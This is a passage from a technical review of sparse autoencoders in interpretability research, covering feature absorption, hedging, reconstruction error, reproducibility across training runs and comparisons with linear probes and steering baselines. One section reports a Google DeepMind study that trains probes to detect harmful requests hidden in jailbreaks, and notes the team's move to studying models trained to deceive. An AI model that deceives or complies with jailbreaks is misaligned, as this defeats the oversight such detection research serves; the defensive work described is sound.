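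Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. When the common feature's strength varied slightly, the learned feature for it fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs where both true features were at full strength. It switched off completely when the common feature's strength fell to 0.75. When the rare feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the learned feature's strength fell to 0.67. A test that only checks whether a feature is active would miss partial absorption.

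### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues first find the feature, or small group of features, that best detects a given first letter. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features activates. A token counts as absorbed if one other feature has by far the largest ablation effect and the cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's is above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

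They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues, and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. No dictionary's letter features performed as well as the probes. The letter features were precise but missed many words when few features were active per token, and they missed few words but were imprecise when many were active.

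Chanin and colleagues consider their absorption rate an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing direction. Shi and colleagues note that the detection method relies on hand-set thresholds and that nobody has estimated how often it gives false alarms. The method works only in the first 18 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by later layers attention has moved the information about the letter to another token. First letters may be an unusually bad case, since dictionaries contain many features for single words and every word implies a first letter. The absorption rate for a concept such as deception is unknown.

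### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but mixes more true features together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that when a dictionary has no room for a true feature, other features correlated with it take on part of its direction.

Suppose a dictionary has only one feature, with the same direction in the encoder and decoder and no biases. "Starts with S" occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with "short" on another 10%. If the feature points along w_1, the direction for "starts with S", the average squared error is 0.10, because the reconstruction lacks w_2, the direction for "short", on 10% of inputs. Turning the feature 17 degrees towards w_2 lowers the error to 0.07. The feature still fires on exactly the inputs that start with S, so it would get a perfect rating as a detector of S, but steering with it would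 also add a little of "short".

Unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty, hedging comes from the squared error, and in this example a stronger penalty does not remove it. To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained dictionaries and continued training. If an old feature contains part of a direction, it should lose that part once the direction has its own feature. In Gemma 2 2B, the old features shifted along the new directions by more than chance at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536. The shift was by far the largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer.

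### Arbitrary divisions

A dictionary can also split a concept between two features. This is harmless if the split is easy to describe. For example, Chanin and colleagues found two features for words starting with L, one for capitals and one for lowercase. Kim and colleagues call it incoherent splitting when the division follows no sensible rule, such as one between "state" and other words beginning with "sta". Rating features one at a time doesn't detect this problem.

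Their DECODE system selects features whose decoder directions are similar, with a cosine of at least 0.40 by default, and shows side by side the texts that activate them. The three researchers who used it ended up with 57, 18 and 42 such features out of 16,384, or at most 0.35%. These counts are probably too low, because each researcher's results included only 23 to 44% of the features with incoherent splits in the slower check. Selecting pairs by direction would also miss many cases of absorption. For example, the "short" feature would probably never appear next to the S feature, because its cosine with the S direction is only 0.12.

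### The share of loss recovered

Completeness is hard to test because nobody has a list of what a language model represents. Bricken and colleagues instead measured how well their one-block model predicted text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations. They compared this loss, L_rec, with the loss of the intact model, L_model, and the loss with all the MLP activations set to zero, L_zero:

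share recovered = (L_zero − L_rec)/(L_zero − L_model)

A dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the loss, and one with 32 times as many features (131,072) recovered 94.5%.

The share of loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline, which is often the loss with the activations set to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros. The share recovered is 4.8/5, or 96%. If the activations are replaced by their average instead and the loss is 5.0, the share is 1.8/2, or 90%, for the same dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that some studies use zeros and others use averages, so their percentages are not comparable. Setting activations to zero in the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, which makes a high share especially easy to reach there.

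The share is also an average over tokens, so it can hide the complete loss of a rare ability. And it doesn't show whether the features are the right ones, since a dictionary that copied every neuron would recover 100%.

Explained variance has a similar weakness, because a small part of an activation vector can have most of the effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and others split vectors for concepts into two parts. One part, made up of directions that affect which words the model is likely to produce, held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A dictionary that missed only the smaller part would still explain over 90% of the variance in these vectors.

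Board games allow a more direct test, because every position has a known list of properties, such as which piece is on which square. Shi and colleagues report results by Karvonen and others for a transformer trained on chess games. When a single feature had to detect each property, the best dictionaries scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect. When several precise features could detect a property together, the score for reconstructing the board was 0.85. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both tests. The dictionaries therefore captured most of the information about the board, but often spread it over several features, and some of it was missing.

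### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers call the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction the dark matter of sparse autoencoders. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that this difference has a good deal of structure, so leaving it out of the features matters more than it would if it were random noise.

In public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear formula applied to the original activation vector predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The formula for each dictionary was fitted on 150,000 tokens and tested on 97,000 others. A similar formula for the error's squared length typically predicted 70 to 95% of its variation. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

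Missing features would make the error predictable in this way. If the dictionary lacks a true feature with direction w and strength z, the error contains z·w, and a linear formula can estimate z from the activations. Shrunken feature strengths would also make the error predictable, but Engels and colleagues found that they were not the main cause.

The part of the error that the formula cannot predict seems to differ from the part it can. In the middle layers, when dictionaries grew and the number of active features stayed fixed, the predictable part shrank but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. New autoencoders reconstructed the unpredictable part less well than the predictable part, and the features they learned from it were less interpretable. Both parts hurt the model's predictions in proportion to their size. The unpredictable part may come from the autoencoder's mistakes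 or from structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot represent.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share of the variance:

0.186 + 2.708·k^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 22% for one of about a million. It never falls below 18.6%, however large k becomes. This limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested, so it doesn't prove that larger dictionaries would stop improving there.

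Errors become more important when researchers trace a computation through many layers. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic did this for an 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. When the paths from input to output were weighted by strength, 39% of them passed through at least one unexplained error, and the rest ran only through features.

### Features that need more than one direction

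Some of what a layer represents may not fit a list of separate directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and others found the days of the week arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional part of the activations of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. The months of the year also form a circle.

A sparse autoencoder could represent the week with seven features, one for each day. If their directions were evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine would be 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart. Each feature would be monosemantic and easy to name. But the order of the days, including that Monday follows Sunday, would appear only in the angles between the seven directions.

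It is less clear whether models compute with these circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the circular part had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. GPT-2 Small has equally recognisable circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Shi and colleagues cite a competing explanation that a circle arises from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

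Dictionaries tend to break such shapes into pieces. In experiments by Bhalla and others on Llama 3.1 8B, most dictionaries represented years with some features for the last digit and others for the decade. Researchers learn little about the whole arrangement from describing one of these features, so they need a way to find the group. For colours, days and temperatures, statistics on which features fire together identified the groups, but similarity between decoder directions did not.

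### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka training is the best-tested remedy for absorption. It sharply reduces absorption at a given dictionary size. SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that absorption worsened as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features in every design except Matryoshka. At the largest size, Matryoshka dictionaries also scored best on five of the eight measures, although a later audit advised against using two of the eight.

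Matryoshka training makes hedging worse, because the inner dictionaries are small and each has to reconstruct the whole activation vector. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each nested dictionary counts in the loss, but both problems remained. Dominant features remained harder to describe in Matryoshka dictionaries. In Zhang and Wang's ranking test, accuracy was 61.6% for the most dominant quarter of features and 66.5% for the least dominant. Because the training imposes an order from general to specific, finding such an order in the dictionary is not evidence that the network has one.

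Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the unpredictable part of the error. A slower search for the best feature strengths on each input helped only slightly. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers helped more, which suggests that some of what one layer's dictionary misses is easier to recover from another layer.

Another approach is to train the autoencoder on how its reconstruction affects the rest of the model, so that it uses fewer features for variation that has no effect. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and others in which the direction with the most variance at one place in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained this way used two.

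## Whether repeated training finds the same features

If features are parts of the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find them again. To check this, researchers first need a rule for matching features between the two autoencoders. Each autoencoder starts from random weights and can learn its features in any order, so feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 3,081 in the other, or to none.

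### Matching two dictionaries

The matching rule that takes the least compute compares decoder directions. For each feature in one dictionary, researchers compute the cosine between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the other, and keep the highest. This needs only the weights, but both dictionaries must describe the same activations, because the coordinates of two separately trained networks don't correspond.

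Another rule is to run both dictionaries on the same text and match the features whose activations correlate most. This also works across networks, but the result depends on the text. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since two dictionaries of 131,072 features each have about 17 billion pairs. Peng and colleagues used compressed records of the activations to pick 32 candidates per feature, and calculated exact correlations only for those. The two rules tend to agree on close matches. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that for pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounts for 87% of the variation in activation similarity.

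Matching each feature to the most similar one in the other dictionary can count one feature several times. If one dictionary has three near-copies of a feature and the other has one, all three copies are matched to it, whereas one-to-one assignment matches only one of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used the Hungarian algorithm for one-to-one assignment, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The choice of rule usually makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both and found almost identical sets of matched features.

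Most of these studies count a pair as the same feature if the cosine is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance would almost never produce a match this close. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16. But two features that meet the threshold can still have different meanings. A red-square feature that points halfway between "red" and "square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either.

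### A different network

The hardest test changes the language model as well as the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-block transformer from different random weights, trained a dictionary on it, and matched each feature to the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The comparison favored features, because each had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. Both dictionaries were also learned from the same kind of text, so some matches may reflect patterns in the text more than similar computations in the two models.

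Peng and colleagues compared two models that differ much more, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These embedding models turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare texts. Each model's dictionary had 131,072 features. About 11,000 pairs of features, or 8% of each dictionary, had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 pairs had at least 0.5. Some of the matched features are very specific, such as those for trigonometric half-angle identities and for milkvetch, a group of plants.

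### A different random start

The seed is the number that determines an autoencoder's random initial weights. Retraining with only the seed changed should be the easiest test for a feature to pass, because the network, the data and the settings all stay the same.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder chose the same counterpart in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this test, 42% of features were shared. The similarities fell into two separate groups, high and low, so lowering the threshold a little would not turn most of the other features into matches. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features per autoencoder, 30% of features were shared.

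They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active on a token. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the autoencoder's design:

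| Design | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gives by far the most repeatable dictionaries, but two runs can agree because they make the same mistake. The penalty favors combined features, such as red square, in every run, so every run may learn them. For the same reason, every run may learn a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short".

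Unstable features matter less to the network, at least individually. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the machine-written descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

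Repeated training reveals a problem that ratings miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found, as Heap and colleagues had, that many features had descriptions that predicted their activations well. But few of these features reappeared when they retrained the autoencoders with another seed.

### A different amount of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. In Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million vectors recovered almost as much of the model's loss as the reference, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points, but only 2.2% of the features were shared. With 50 million vectors, the share rose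 to 28.9%. For ReLU autoencoders, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range.

Ghosh and colleagues also report a more lenient measure, the share of features that get the same counterpart whether they are matched by encoder or by decoder, however low the cosine. This share was already 67% for BatchTopK at 5 million vectors. But such a match is weak evidence that two features have the same meaning. In one such pair from the ReLU autoencoders, one feature fires on medical words and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

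The runs may also have started from the same random weights, which would make their features more likely to match. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely if the starting weights had been different. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar problem with the first Gemma Scope release. Its developers told them that all its autoencoders used one seed, so a published finding that dictionaries for neighbouring layers match may partly result from the shared seed.

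### A different dictionary size

Increasing k, the number of features in the dictionary, can also replace one feature with several, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, the base64 feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 became three features in the dictionary of 4,096 and many in the one of 16,384. It is therefore unclear which dictionary, if any, contains the network's own units.

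Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic. Atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features.

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by inserting features from a larger dictionary into it. The reconstruction error falls if an inserted feature is new, and rises if the smaller dictionary already represents the same thing, because the reconstruction then contains it twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary mostly lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary was missing information and not just representing it more coarsely. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below this threshold. One of them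 fires on "make sure", and its nearest relatives in the dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary from about four items in a list of 2,304. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" as a sum of items for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's items, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The items resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features, so many features in large dictionaries seem to be combinations of the ones that small dictionaries learn.

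The evidence that a single dictionary is incomplete is strong, but the evidence that its features are not atomic is weaker. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. A network might also have a separate variable for Einstein whose direction is close to the one for scientists because the two often occur together.

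### Features that persist

Peng and colleagues argue the other side. If their recovery principle applies to real models, larger dictionaries should keep many of the features that smaller ones find. They tested this on the two embedding models, using TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the Gemini features and 69% of the Nemotron features had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The shares were lower for dictionaries of 512 features (59% and 51%) and 32,768 features (48% and 39%). Frequent features were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

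Some features also reappeared when the training text changed. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five text mixtures, including one made from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across any two mixtures. For PCA directions, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similar data alone does not explain the matches.

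The most surprising prediction is that a broad feature can disappear when it splits into narrower ones, then return in a larger dictionary. This happened to a feature for words beginning with "a". In the Gemini dictionary of 512 features, one feature fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". In the dictionary of 2,048, the best feature for "a" fired on only 24% of them, because a narrower "ab" feature fired in its place. In the dictionary of 131,072, a broad "a" feature was back, firing on 95% of them, and that dictionary also had an "ab" feature.

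The small dictionaries in this experiment had 32 active features per text, and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the small ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, which favours combined features.

### Do the results conflict?

One side reports that 70% of features persist and the other that 70% fail to come back, but the figures come from dictionaries of very different sizes. Peng and colleagues also repeated some of their training with a second seed. Their results line up well with those of the sceptics:

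| Study and model | Features (k) | Share matched in another run |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues, Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

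All six rows use TopK autoencoders and a threshold of 0.7, but Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match. The models differ too, so the neat ordering is partly due to chance. However, Peng's and Paulo's groups both found that larger dictionaries agree less even within a single model.

Paulo and Belrose describe this as divergence with scale, but the number of matched features in the Gemini dictionaries rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 even as the share fell. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, because its guarantee grows more slowly than k. A larger dictionary gives a longer list of reliable features, but a feature picked at random from it is less likely to be on that list.

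The percentage of features counted as shared depends a good deal on the threshold. For a BatchTopK dictionary of Qwen3-8B trained on 50 million vectors, Ghosh and colleagues counted 18% as shared at 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. The threshold does not explain the disagreement, though, since both sides use 0.7.

The number of active features is a more likely source of real disagreement. Leask and colleagues kept it between 35 and 44 while the dictionary size k grew 128-fold. If Peng and colleagues are right, this would push the larger dictionaries towards combined features such as "Einstein". Repeating the stitching and decomposition tests with more active features would check this. But the share of persistent features in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 fell from 73% with 32 active features to 59% with 128, and TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 also became less stable as the number rose.

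It is also unclear how far the results for embedding models carry over to language models. An embedding model gives one vector per text, while a language model's residual stream has one per token. The vectors in the two embedding models have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so the 4,096-feature dictionaries that gave the 70% figure have at most a third more features than dimensions. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

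### Readable but not repeatable

Features that do not reappear when training is repeated can still be easy to describe. One of the Pythia features that Paulo and Belrose could not match fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on the detection test, where the average was 0.72.

One reason repeated training may find different features is that the dictionary can be too small. Suppose there are 1,000 equally rare true features, but the dictionary has room for only 300 of them, and each run learns a random 300. Every learned feature is then correct, but each has only a 30% chance of appearing in another run.

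The other possibility is that several dictionaries describe the same activations equally well. Suppose part of a layer's activity spreads evenly in all directions over a plane. Three features 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point in the plane, as in the two-neuron example, and they can still do so if all three are rotated by 60 degrees. Each new feature is then 60 degrees from the nearest old ones, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would match. If nearby points correspond to similar texts, people could name all six features.

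Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one run lie mostly in a part of the activation space that has fewer effective dimensions than the part covered by the stable ones. The unstable features of other runs lie in much the same part. They also simulated 80 true features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. Training recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. They do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

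A larger dictionary should help if the current one has too few places for all the rare true features. If the directions are instead arbitrary, researchers should study the plane rather than the features that divide it. For researchers who need single features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

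Whether a named feature recurs across training runs matters more for some claims than for others. If steering along a direction makes a model write about bridges, that remains true even if no other run learns the direction. To claim that the model has a distinct part for bridges, researchers should find the feature again with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and they must also rule out that it is a combination that every run tends to learn. Claims of absence are the weakest, because if one dictionary has no feature for deception, or has one that doesn't activate, another seed might still have produced one that does.

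The seed can also change which design looks best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compared four versions of the Matryoshka autoencoder, each trained with three seeds. A different version scored best with each seed on nine of 34 measures.

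## Practical tasks and comparison with simpler methods

A dictionary can be useful even if another training run would produce different features. To test whether it is useful, researchers choose a task with checkable answers, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare the dictionary with methods that do not need one. The comparison has to account for the data each method needs, since training a dictionary takes up to billions of activation vectors, while a linear probe can often learn a concept from a few hundred labelled examples.

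### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the last token's activation vector from one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

Kantamneni and colleagues gave this vector to five baseline methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on PCA directions, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the answers of similar training examples, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the autoencoder probe, they instead fitted a logistic regression to the strengths of the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They hoped that a probe using a few readable features would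 be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, especially when the training data was scarce or noisy.

To test whether adding autoencoder probes to the available methods improves results, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who tries every method, keeps whichever does best on a validation set and applies it to new examples. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the autoencoder probe did best on the validation set in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option made the average result on new examples slightly worse. The probes also gave no meaningful improvement when there were as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of examples were a "yes". When the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random, logistic regression on the activations still did better on average than the autoencoder probes.

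The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the new texts were of a different kind from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the texts were translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature does not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone rating the feature on English text alone would not have found this failure.

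In 2024, an Anthropic team reported that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. The team used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, rather than its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they also let the baselines combine information from all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more of the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that another positive result also used last-token baselines, but that the studies differ in too many other ways for this to explain the whole disagreement.

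A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, objected to using the same layer for every task. A concept might closely match a few features at one layer but not at another, and a bad choice of layer would hurt a probe that uses few features more than one that uses the whole vector. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The dictionary-based probes' loss to logistic regression is therefore evidence against using a dictionary for this task, but weaker evidence that its features are wrong.

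### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a task with clear practical value, detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The most important test used 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests that were not in the training data.

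An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. No single feature could fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each vector. This probe could use everything the dictionary reconstructs, but it too did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe on the original vectors. The reconstruction had evidently left out some of the relevant information, so having only 20 features was not the only problem.

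The result has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no single variable for harmful intent, and the linear probe may succeed by combining many others, or the variable may exist but the autoencoder failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues did not determine which was correct, but argued that either way the features were not the ones needed for an important task.

The team would not have changed direction over this result alone. Other groups had also published negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and most of the positive results with proper baselines came from niche settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The team therefore gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved to other topics, including models trained to deceive. It kept the autoencoders as a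 tool and wrote that they were not useless, but that the field had probably invested too much in them. It also advised researchers to study the method's known flaws, such as absorption, rather than pursue small improvements in sparsity and reconstruction.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

The best-known comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of features, so each concept was supposed to have its own feature. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. Methods that need labelled examples got 144 per concept, half of which contained the concept.

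In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so an answer that repeats the concept endlessly scores zero.

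| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model. Difference in means takes the average activation vector of texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average of texts that don't. It needs no training, but it beat the autoencoder features on both tests.

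The two rows for features show how much detection depends on the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the description and picked the feature that best separated the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, so detection in the synthetic texts probably didn't require much understanding of meaning. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results for sparse autoencoders at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to be about single tokens.

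### A partial rebuttal in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better descriptions would help. According to its subtitle, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but the paper replies to *AxBench* on steering and does not revisit the 113 detection tasks.

Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags in three steps:

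1. For every post, calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and predict the tag if this share is above a threshold.
2. Score each pair of feature and tag by F1, adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. Drop features that a separate test rates as having little effect on the output, and keep the 50 best pairs.

On several forums, steering with these features in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*. Steering with features came close to prompting when the judge rated only whether the concept was present, but prompting had a higher overall score.

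One hundred random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions still scored about as poorly as in *AxBench*, so better measurement alone does not explain the improvement. Leaving out the third step, the test of output effects, made little difference, so that step does not explain it either. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They write that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for every concept, so the two studies may not have differed in this.

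The more important change was the choice of concepts. *AxBench* began with a random sample of concepts and tested whether a feature could steer towards each one. Jørgensen and Hansen searched about 131,000 features for the 50 that best matched any tag on a forum. Their concepts were also simpler, which raised the scores for prompting as well. They took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which tested LoRA on the original concepts, so LoRA's score on the simpler ones is unknown. The reply is good evidence that some features steer well and that machine-written descriptions hide this, but it does not show that someone with a particular concept in mind will find a good feature for it.

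Lamsiyah and colleagues compared two ways of steering a concept fixed in advance, the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Steering by difference in means scored 84.5 on a measure that combines the right language with a relevant answer, while the same method applied to the autoencoder's feature strengths scored 42.3. The best settings for the two methods were at different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the autoencoder.

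### A task that uses the whole dictionary

In October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* reported that a method using sparse autoencoders clearly outperformed simpler ones at matching mathematical statements across formal languages that computers can check. Given a statement in Lean 4, for example, the method has to find the same statement in HOL Light or Metamath.

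The method represents each statement by how strongly each feature activates in Gemma 2 9B and gives rare features more weight, much as a search engine gives more weight to rare words. Two statements that share a rare feature then count as more alike than two that share a common one. On these two pairs of languages, the method beat every baseline at all the layers and dictionary sizes tested.

Two controls show that the gain depends on both learned features and the extra weight for rare ones. Without the extra weight, the feature strengths did worse than the plain activation vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons and only slightly better in the other three. With the extra weight but a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, the method did worse than the plain vectors on every task. The tasks don't require a description of any feature, so the results show that the dictionary as a whole is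 a useful set of coordinates, but they don't show that each feature's label is accurate.

### What SAEBench measures

Most new autoencoder designs are compared with older autoencoders, not with other methods, and the usual standard is SAEBench. Besides reconstruction, it includes these tests of general quality:

- Sparse probing measures how well a few features can classify texts by properties such as language or profession. The original version has five datasets. A later version, called sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.
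- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. If every doctor in its training texts is a man, a classifier for professions partly learns to detect gender. The test ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each class, such as each profession. It ablates the features that matter most to one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the damage to the others.
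- Automated interpretability has a language model describe features and then predict where they fire.
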